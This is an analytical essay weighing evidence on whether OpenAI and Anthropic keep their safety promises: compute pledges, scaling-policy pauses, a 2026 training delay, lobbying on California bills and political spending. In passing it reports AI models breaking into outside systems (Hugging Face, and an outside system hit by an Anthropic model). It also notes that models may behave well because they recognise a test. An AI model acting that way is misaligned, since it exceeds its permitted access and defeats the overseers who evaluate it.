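OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Axios reported that Altman and Brockman had already replied to Leike, saying that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work" and that it was fine if safety delayed releases. Nobody could check that reply against a budget.

In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was dedicating to safety research. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, answered that the company continued to uphold its commitment, which "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". NDTV described the commitment as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, omitting that it covered only those the company had secured by July 2023.

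OpenAI's announcement dedicated the compute to a research problem, superintelligence alignment, and said that many teams would contribute, so critics who say that OpenAI promised it to Leike's team are not quite right. But Kwon's version fits the announcement less well, because OpenAI wrote that the new team's work came in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI can count all its safety work towards the 20%, it may have been able to keep the promise without doing anything new.

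Kwon gave the senators no figures. Suppose a company that had kept such a promise would publish figures 40% of the time, and one that had broken it never would. Then the lack of figures favours a breach by about 1.7 to 1. This agrees with Kahn's six sources, though it is weak evidence compared with them.

### What Anthropic's early supporters understood

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought its leaders had promised not to speed up the AI race. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, recalled in 2024 that he had talked to Amodei at length in October 2022. He came away with the impression that Anthropic would build models as capable as any in existence to study their safety, but would release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had a similar impression.

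Anthropic's public wording was looser. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating them, but it did not promise to keep its best models off the market. A month later, TechCrunch described an investor pitch in which Anthropic proposed to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its competitors on most of the common tests.

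Branwen and Moskovitz can testify first-hand to what Amodei led them to believe, but either of them could have mistaken a plan for a promise. Anthropic had also acted in a way that fitted their account, to its own disadvantage. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but kept it for safety research, and that November OpenAI released ChatGPT and won most of the public's attention. Leaders who were only pretending to worry about a race would probably have released Claude, although Anthropic's leaders may not have guessed how valuable a chatbot would be.

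One participant in the LessWrong dispute thought it was probably good that Anthropic had built such advanced models, but also thought its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. Breaking a promise can be the right decision, but outsiders should still trust the company's next promise less.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy of September 2023 was much firmer than anything the company had said about the frontier. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic had to pause training if it was about to build a model before the safeguards for it were ready. The policy allowed for loosening these rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it might cause a global catastrophe.

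In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, writing that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate protections. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitment to pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company argued that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It had also hoped that governments would act, but said they were moving slowly. It has since repeated its argument about competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the company says that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not lead to the wider deliberation that is missing.

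Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models instead. Whether outsiders must review a report in full depends on how much of it Anthropic has blacked out and how capable the model is, and Anthropic judges both.

The Anthropic employee with the private list of redlines has shared some of them, including a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy. A reader asked him why the February revision didn't count as a violation. A company that can amend a rule whenever it becomes too burdensome never has to violate it, so staff who promise to resign over a violation may protect the public less than they intend to.

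### Deceit, poor self-prediction or a change of mind

The February decision has at least three possible explanations. Anthropic's leaders may never have meant to pause. They may have meant it in 2023 without realising that they would give in once a pause would hurt the company. Or they may have been ready to keep the promise under the conditions they expected, but dropped it because conditions turned out differently.

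| | Deceit | Poor self-prediction | Reasonable change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders say at the time | Different things to supporters and investors | The same confident promise to everyone | A promise that names the conditions for dropping it |
| When they drop the promise | Before it costs them anything | When it is about to cost them a lot | When the facts change, even if keeping it is still cheap |
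| How they explain it | They deny that it was a promise | They blame circumstances that they could have foreseen | They say which expectation was wrong |
| What they do at the next expensive choice | Give way, unless people are watching | Probably give way | Keep the new promise |

Some of the evidence supports each explanation. The pitch to investors and the conversation with Branwen sound like different messages for different audiences, which favours deceit, but Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 counts against it. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, yet the only exception it wrote down was for an extreme emergency, so it seems to have misjudged how it would respond to ordinary competition. But Kaplan and his colleagues said which expectations had been wrong, and Anthropic had warned about less careful competitors in the 2024 revision, 16 months before it acted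 on the problem.

As far as outsiders know, the policy never forced Anthropic to stop training before the company removed that requirement. It did lead Anthropic to add stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached a more dangerous level of capability. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft of the model by sophisticated insiders.

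Suppose an outsider started with a 20% chance of deceit, 40% of poor self-prediction and 40% of a reasonable change of mind. Suppose also that the chance of Anthropic dropping the commitment before it had ever forced a pause was 90% under deceit, 80% under poor self-prediction and 40% under a reasonable change of mind. Once Anthropic dropped it, the three chances would become 27%, 48% and 24%. The decision makes a reasonable change of mind much less likely, but it barely changes the relative odds of deceit and poor self-prediction.

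Someone who only wants to predict what Anthropic will do doesn't need to know whether its leaders were insincere or misjudged their own future behaviour, since both explanations imply that they tend to give way when safety is expensive. The distinction matters when deciding whether to believe Amodei's description of a meeting, because a person who misjudges his own future behaviour may still be truthful about the past. Colleagues' testimony is more useful for this second purpose, because they can say whether the leaders privately treated the pause as real, for instance by planning for the revenue they would lose.

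### Six weeks or three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

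Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, so the delay fits his stated view. It fits less well with the company's reason for dropping its promise to pause, which was that stopping alone only changes who is in front. By that reasoning, a delay by Anthropic alone should do the same. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he presumably also expected that Anthropic could delay that long and still keep its place among them.

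The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay's length. That is plausible because other labs keep training models and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that very low risk would require many years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement.

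The estimate is little help in judging whether Amodei is sincere, because someone can give up a lot and achieve almost nothing. A better measure is how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. The company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue in August, according to Kahn (2026), or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. It kept selling its existing models during the delay, so it would lose only part of the revenue a newer model would have added, and nobody outside can say how much. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may turn out to be the bigger sacrifice.

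OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer after the break-in at Hugging Face, when almost any company would have wanted to be seen doing something. If Anthropic had no such incident to respond to, its delay is better evidence of what its leaders want than OpenAI's pause is. But outsiders have only Amodei's word that there was no such incident, and Anthropic had discovered in August that one of its own models had broken into an outside system.

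Suppose that leaders who had reasonably changed their minds would make a delay like this 40% of the time, leaders who were bad at predicting themselves 20% of the time, and deceitful leaders 10% of the time. Before the delay, the chances of these three explanations were 24%, 48% and 27%. After it, they are 44%, 44% and 12%. The delay returns the chance of a reasonable change of mind to roughly where it was before the February decision, and leaves deceit less likely than it was at the start.

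Some critics had already made up their minds about Amodei. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned but not concerned enough to delay selling shares to the public. Postponing the sale would have been strong evidence that he was worried, but outsiders can learn little from his going ahead, since a worried leader who thought he needed money to stay at the frontier would have done the same. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Critics' predictions can be checked too, and this one looks a little worse after November.

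### "Not a safe AI company"

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. More than a thousand people signed it within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

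Most of the signers were judging Anthropic from the outside. Anyone who already knew about the February decision and the race learned very little from their signatures, except that many thoughtful people had reached the same conclusion from the same facts. Their reasons seem to have differed, because some wanted AI development to slow down and others wanted it to speed up.

"Safe" is ambiguous as well. Coxon called Anthropic far more responsible than OpenAI but still thought Anthropic was gambling with people's lives. Someone who agrees with him could sign the statement and also advise a friend to choose Anthropic over its competitors. The statement is more useful as a summary of a case against the company than as testimony about it.

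The dates don't show whether the delay was a response to the statement, because Amodei said only that the company had decided "recently" and that the delay began in November. Public criticism may have affected when or how prominently he announced the delay without having caused it.

### What makes an act informative

An act is evidence of good intentions only if a lab with good intentions is more likely to do it than a lab without them. Releasing a safety report that the law requires is no evidence, because every lab has to do it. How much a lab gives up by acting also matters, provided that, as in Spence's signaling model, an insincere lab would have to give up more.

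It also matters whether the lab can reverse what it did. Suppose a safety measure costs a lab $100 million a month, and the praise for announcing it is worth $300 million. An insincere lab could announce it, quietly drop it after two months and come out $100 million ahead. If the lab had to keep the measure for a year, it would lose $900 million, so it probably wouldn't adopt it.

OpenAI's charter made an unusual promise that if another project came close to safely building AI as capable as people, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this promise his main safety demand in the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's investment. According to Tech Brew, he learned as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a project, which made the promise easy to undo.

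Finally, outsiders need to be able to check that the act took place. Suppose sincere labs delay training 40% of the time and insincere labs 10% of the time. A delay then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of sincerity. If nobody can check, and insincere labs falsely announce a delay another 20% of the time, the announcement has a ratio of only 40 to 30, or about 1.3.

| Act | Would an insincere lab do it too? | Cost to the lab | Can the lab go back on it? | Can outsiders check it? |
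|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge, 2023 | Probably, since announcing it cost nothing | High, if kept | Yes, in any quarterly budget | Only through leaks |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Possibly, if it expected to amend it | High, but only if it forced a pause | Yes, with a public revision | The text, but not all of the tests behind it |
| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Probably, after a public break-in | Two weeks | It was always temporary | Mostly not |
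| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Less likely | At least six weeks of lost time | It can end the delay early, but can't recover the weeks | Partly, through staff and release dates |

None of the four does well in every column, though the training delay probably comes closest. A lab would take a risk by faking a delay, because everyone who works on pretraining would know whether a run had started. Outsiders would still rely on insiders to speak up, so even evidence about conduct often depends on testimony. But an employee who says "the run started in November" is reporting an act, and outsiders can weigh that far more easily than her opinion of Amodei.

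Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, wanted something better than separate decisions of this kind. After an earlier round of temporary changes at Anthropic, he told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading labs. Until February, Anthropic had a rule that set out in advance when it would slow down. Such a rule is more informative than a delay announced afterwards, because outsiders can also see when the lab should have slowed down and didn't.

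Amodei made one conditional promise in his November essay. He believed AI could be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders could never tell whether he had broken this promise, because it depends on what he believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The promise would be worth much more if Amodei listed the test results that would change his mind.

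### Keeping a record

A simple way to turn a record of similar choices into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which suits someone who begins with no idea how reliable a promiser is:

chance of keeping the next promise = (promises kept + 1) ÷ (promises tested + 2)

A lab that has broken the only expensive promise anyone has tested gets an estimated 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, chance of keeping the next one. A lab that has kept nine out of ten gets 83%. If Anthropic's February decision counts as a failure and holding Claude back in 2022 counts as a success, Anthropic gets 50%, the same as a lab with no track record.

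It is hard to decide which promises to count. Labs keep dozens of easy ones, such as publishing a report on time, and a defender could include them all, while a critic could list only the broken ones. A fair record would include every promise that became hard to keep, and ideally somebody would write the list before anyone knows how the promises turned out. Amodei has given outsiders an entry to check in January, when they can ask whether training resumed because the security and alignment work had met a standard or because the six weeks were up.

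### Acts for an audience

One objection to judging labs by their conduct is that they know people are watching. If outsiders treat a training delay as a sign of sincerity, an insincere lab has a reason to stage one. Labs have the same problem when they test their own models, which may behave well because they recognise the test.

The objection changes the figures for Anthropic. Critics had just called the company unsafe and it was about to sell shares, so deceitful leaders might have had more reason to announce a six-week delay. If they would do so 30% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of deceit after November would be 30%, not 12%.

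The objection applies more to what a lab does in public than to what it does in private. Suppose a sincere lab behaves well 95% of the time both in public and in private, while an insincere one behaves well 95% of the time in public but only 50% in private. Outsiders would then learn nothing about a lab's sincerity from any number of good public acts. One good private act would favour sincerity by 1.9 to 1, and one private lapse would favour insincerity by 10 to 1.

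OpenAI's refusals to give Leike's team extra chips are revealing because the people who made them were dividing up a quarterly budget and had no reason to expect outsiders to find out. Outsiders rarely see decisions like that until someone leaks them or a court demands the records, and a leaker may choose the worst ones. Labs could make good behavior harder to stage by letting outside evaluators publish their findings without the company's approval, or by reporting their own accidents before anyone else discovers them.

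Safety work done for show can still do some good. If Anthropic spent six weeks improving its security only to impress investors, its model weights are as hard to steal as if it had meant well. But the public should expect a lab that does safety work only to impress people to stop when those people lose interest.

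## Lobbying records compared with public positions

When a lab asks lawmakers to change a bill, it is mostly trying to persuade a few officials, so its requests are closer to private conduct than its announcements are. Requests also have to be specific, because an official needs to know which clause to delete and what to put in its place. Companies often make them in writing, and some of the documents later become public. A company that asks a legislator for a strict rule may get one, so it takes a greater risk than a chief executive who calls for regulation at a conference, where the audience can't impose any.

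A lab will complain about a badly drafted bill whether it wants weak rules or good ones, so outsiders can't easily infer its intentions from the complaint.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents showing that OpenAI had asked for lighter treatment under the AI Act. Time had obtained the documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it calls high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants. Officials were still deciding how to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3, which customers can use for almost anything.

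OpenAI set out its requests in a seven-page paper in September 2022. One draft of the Act exempted the maker of a general-purpose system from the high-risk duties if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless the maker had good reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI reasonably objected that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting any maker that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

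Officials could have fixed the same problem by abolishing the exemption, so that makers had the same duties whether or not they looked for misuse. OpenAI instead proposed a solution that kept it exempt. A lab that wanted weak rules would do that, but so might one that sincerely thought the duties should fall on the companies that use a system for high-risk purposes. The US government presented a similar argument to the EU that autumn, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). The government said makers may know little about how their customers use a system. But it was not a neutral party, because it wanted American companies to do well.

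Some of OpenAI's other requests look like ordinary drafting. It wanted to make safety improvements without waiting for a new official assessment, and offered to reverse any change it later had reason to think was harmful and have that change assessed. It agreed that systems that make hiring decisions should count as high-risk, but thought systems that help somebody write a job description should not. Its most self-serving request was probably to drop an amendment covering systems whose text people could mistake for a human's. It feared the amendment would make GPT-3 high-risk, and suggested relying on the Act's labelling rules instead.

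The European Parliament left that amendment out of the text it approved in June 2023. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI was basically saying "trust us to self-regulate". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that European policymakers had asked for the company's views and that the Act had since changed substantially. OpenAI also said it had supported a later compromise, which gave makers of powerful models a shorter list of duties.

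The dates weaken the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate, and he could honestly have decided in the meantime that powerful models needed licences. His remarks in London later in May 2023 are a better comparison. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the warning. Even then, he could have wanted strict rules of a different kind. Someone who had worked on both the European paper and the Senate testimony could say whether the company had changed its mind or was telling different audiences different things.

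### OpenAI opposes SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to publish a safety and security protocol and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, and noted that it had no licensing system. In that respect it was milder than what Altman had asked the Senate for.

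OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In a letter of 21 August to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because risks such as biological weapons are matters of national security. Jason Kwon, who signed the letter, also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the attorney general's powers only to argue that the federal government should handle such matters, and he proposed no amendments. A lab whose real objection was to the bill's drafting would normally say what was wrong with it.

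OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal rules, however. Altman had asked Congress, not California, for a licensing agency. Some politicians with no stake in OpenAI also disliked the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that it still had "substantial problems" after lawmakers had amended it. But the federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported would have backed a government AI safety institute and shared research resources, and paid for AI education. Kwon named no bill that would have imposed strict rules on labs, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't want them.

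### The former employees' reply

The next day two former employees answered OpenAI in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), an open letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the leaders of the legislature. They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They wrote that its complaints about the bill "don't seem in good faith".

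Most of their argument depends on public facts. OpenAI and other labs had already promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, that they would do much of what the bill required. The bill also applied to any company doing business in California, so developers could not escape it by moving. Wiener said the warning that developers would leave was a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), and Altman had already made a similar threat to Europe without carrying it out. Readers can accept these strong points without trusting either man.

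The two men's inside knowledge is more useful for judging whether voluntary promises could substitute for a law. They wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India too early, in breach of its own safety procedures. Because that claim is about an act, the company's records could confirm or refute it.

Neither man knew first-hand why OpenAI opposed the bill, because both had left months before Kwon wrote his letter. Their claim that OpenAI "knows" the federal proposals are no substitute for the bill is an inference. Business Insider reported that OpenAI strongly disagreed with their description of its position. Kokotajlo signed as a former member of OpenAI's policy staff, so he may have heard colleagues discuss state regulation before he left. An account of any such conversations would have been more informative to outsiders than his opinion of the company's good faith.

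A reader can still weigh the letters together. Suppose a lab that wanted weak rules would write a letter like Kwon's 80% of the time, and a lab that sincerely preferred federal rules would do so 50% of the time. A reader who began at even odds would then put the chance that OpenAI wanted weak rules at 62%. Former employees who already distrusted the company might allege bad faith 90% of the time if the allegation were true and 70% of the time if it were false. Their allegation would raise the figure to at most 67%, and probably less because they based it partly on Kwon's letter, which the reader has already counted.

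In September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed California's AI bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test whether their models could cause severe harm. They could judge this from their own work, so their support is good evidence that the bill was workable, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI's leaders opposed it.

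### Anthropic asks for changes

By contrast, Anthropic (2024) told a state assembly committee in July 2024 that it did not support the bill as written, but would if lawmakers made all the changes it listed. Lawmakers made some of those changes in August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with what Anthropic (2024) told Newsom afterwards, in a letter that Dario Amodei signed.

| Request in July | Result, by Anthropic's account | Would it weaken the bill? |
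|---|---|---|
| Let the state act before any harm only over missing or false safety protocols and imminent catastrophes | Mostly granted, but the attorney general could still seek court orders under the whole bill | Yes, substantially |
| Abolish a planned state agency for frontier models | Granted, but another agency got some of its powers | Yes |
| Make the quality of a lab's protocol count when courts decide who is liable for a catastrophe | Granted | No |
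| Stop requiring cloud companies to identify large customers | Refused | Yes, for cloud companies |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Refused | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Refused | Slightly |

Anthropic said that AI safety was too new for officials to know which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its own scaling policy, yet the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It therefore wanted labs to choose their own precautions and share liability if those proved inadequate and a catastrophe followed, even if someone else had helped cause it. A lab that wanted no rules would be unlikely to volunteer for that liability.

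But liability is a weak deterrent against the disasters Anthropic says it fears most. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage and the lab responsible was worth $20 billion, a court could make it pay for at most 2% of the harm. Amodei had told the Senate in July 2023 that the law should require tests and audits during training, and require models to meet standards before release. Anyone who criticises Altman for calling for licences and then opposing a milder bill should notice that Anthropic also asked for less than Amodei had.

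Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. He also said the cost of compliance was manageable, which undercut the bill's opponents. Saunders and Kokotajlo preferred Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's, although they disagreed with some of Anthropic's changes to the bill.

The LessWrong critic of Anthropic objected that the August letter had no position in its subject line. Kwon's letter was marked "OPPOSE" and Anthropic's July letter "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". The critic said the governor's staff sort letters by these labels, so they would not have counted Anthropic as a supporter. He suspected the company wanted to tell its staff that it had backed the bill and its investors that it hadn't. A simpler explanation is that Amodei was unsure, as he wrote, and Anthropic had promised its support only if it got every change.

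The critic also said that lawmakers had refused only one of Anthropic's main requests, on reporting times, whereas Anthropic listed several unmet requests. Readers can settle this by comparing versions of the bill. That comparison can't test his report that Anthropic's leaders at first argued internally against any state law and softened only after staff objected. If that is true, the August letter is better evidence about the staff than about the leaders. His sources are unnamed, so the claim deserves little weight for now, but many employees must have seen any such argument, and one of them could publicly confirm or deny it.

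An insider could also explain where the request about cloud companies came from. Anthropic said the requirement duplicated federal rules. The requirement would have affected Amazon, a cloud company and one of Anthropic's largest investors, far more than it affected Anthropic. Outsiders should worry about how much investors can influence Anthropic's policy if Amazon asked for the change, but much less if a lawyer at Anthropic simply noticed the duplication.

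### SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice, which led to SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents.

In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, California's AI safety bill, according to KQED. Anthropic (2025) still preferred federal rules, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". The endorsement shows that Anthropic would accept a state law when Congress did nothing, but it shows little about how much regulation the company would accept, because Anthropic already published a safety policy and the law would mostly burden labs that were less open. Lawmakers had removed a requirement for outside audits earlier that month, according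 to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*, so we can't infer from Anthropic's support whether it would still accept the audits that Amodei had recommended in 2023.

OpenAI had written to Newsom a month earlier. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a lab as complying with state rules if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wanted to avoid duplicate rules, which is sensible, and to protect small developers, which had little to do with SB 53 because its main duties fall on the largest companies. Lehane did not suggest that California check whether the other framework was as strict as its own law, or whether the lab was obeying it. A lab that objected only to duplication could easily have offered both checks.

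Supporters of SB 53 also accused OpenAI of intimidation. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small campaign group, said that OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Musk to demand Calvin's private messages about the bill. Kwon replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the demand "doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so. His remark is credible evidence of what he thought, because he made it while he still worked there, but he didn't claim to know why the lawyers had made the demand.

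In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, connects the request to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face that summer.

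OpenAI may have asked for the rule simply because it learned from the break-in. But it had also strengthened its own monitoring of models in training and testing, so the rule would require little further work from it and force competitors to catch up. Either motive could explain the request. Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI asked for a rule that it did not yet meet.

OpenAI had also come to favour what it called "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws first and Congress follows, according to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*. This is nearly the opposite of what Kwon argued in 2024. Perhaps the company gave up waiting for Congress, as Anthropic had done earlier, or perhaps the federal argument had only been a convenient reason to oppose SB 1047. Someone who helped draft both positions would know whether OpenAI's policy staff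 had believed the first.

A company can also back a rule to prevent a stronger one. When OpenAI proposed a ballot initiative on chatbots and children, *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, from State Senator Steve Padilla's office, accused the company of trying to lock weak protections into California's constitution. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it strongly supported a new bill on the subject that Padilla co-authored. Supporting a critic's bill makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI only wanted weak rules, though it may also have seen that the bill was going to pass.

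### Political spending

Campaign donations can show how much a donor cares about an issue, but not always which issue. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its backers promised more than $100 million. The largest included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The group wants one national framework for AI instead of different state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law similar to SB 53.

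Brockman spent his own money, and OpenAI told its staff in February 2026 that the company would not give to super PACs, so outsiders shouldn't treat his donations as company policy. They are still evidence about one of OpenAI's most powerful leaders, and they seem inconsistent with the company's later request for a stricter SB 53. He might have disagreed with his colleagues about state laws, or tolerated the attack on Bores because he wanted other things from the group. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. That gift is even harder to interpret, because a president makes decisions about far more than AI.

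In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, saying that opponents of such safeguards had much more money. The gift fits the company's public position, but it was small for Anthropic, which by August was taking in that much revenue in less than three hours. Stricter rules might also hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic. Meta, which favours light regulation, planned to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own groups.

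Candidates' voting records can help show whether a political donor group objects to bad bills or to regulation in general. A group that dislikes only bad drafting should sometimes support politicians who have written strict but careful AI laws. Outsiders could list every candidate who has sponsored such a law and check which of them each group helped or attacked. A group's advertisements are a poor guide to its objections, because it can attack a candidate over anything that might lose him votes.

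### What the records leave out

Outsiders see only some of what companies ask for. In the United States, federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so a reporter repeating Perrigo's investigation there would have to rely on leaks. Nonprofit groups such as Public First Action usually don't have to name their donors. The public knows about Anthropic's gift to the group because the company announced it.

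Trade associations make it harder to trace who is responsible for a lobbying position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents many kinds of businesses, urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. A member may disagree with its association, or may be glad to have someone else oppose a popular bill. Outsiders can ask a lab whether it agrees with its associations' statements, and a refusal to answer would be mildly suspicious.

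A lab's lobbyists may not speak for its leaders. A state policy manager signed Anthropic's July letter on SB 1047, and could have asked for changes that Amodei cared little about. Amodei signed the August letter himself, so it is better evidence of his views. Lobbyists also ask for more than they expect to get. Anthropic said it would support the bill if lawmakers made all its changes, but might not if they made only some. Someone who attended its policy meetings would know which changes it was willing to give up.
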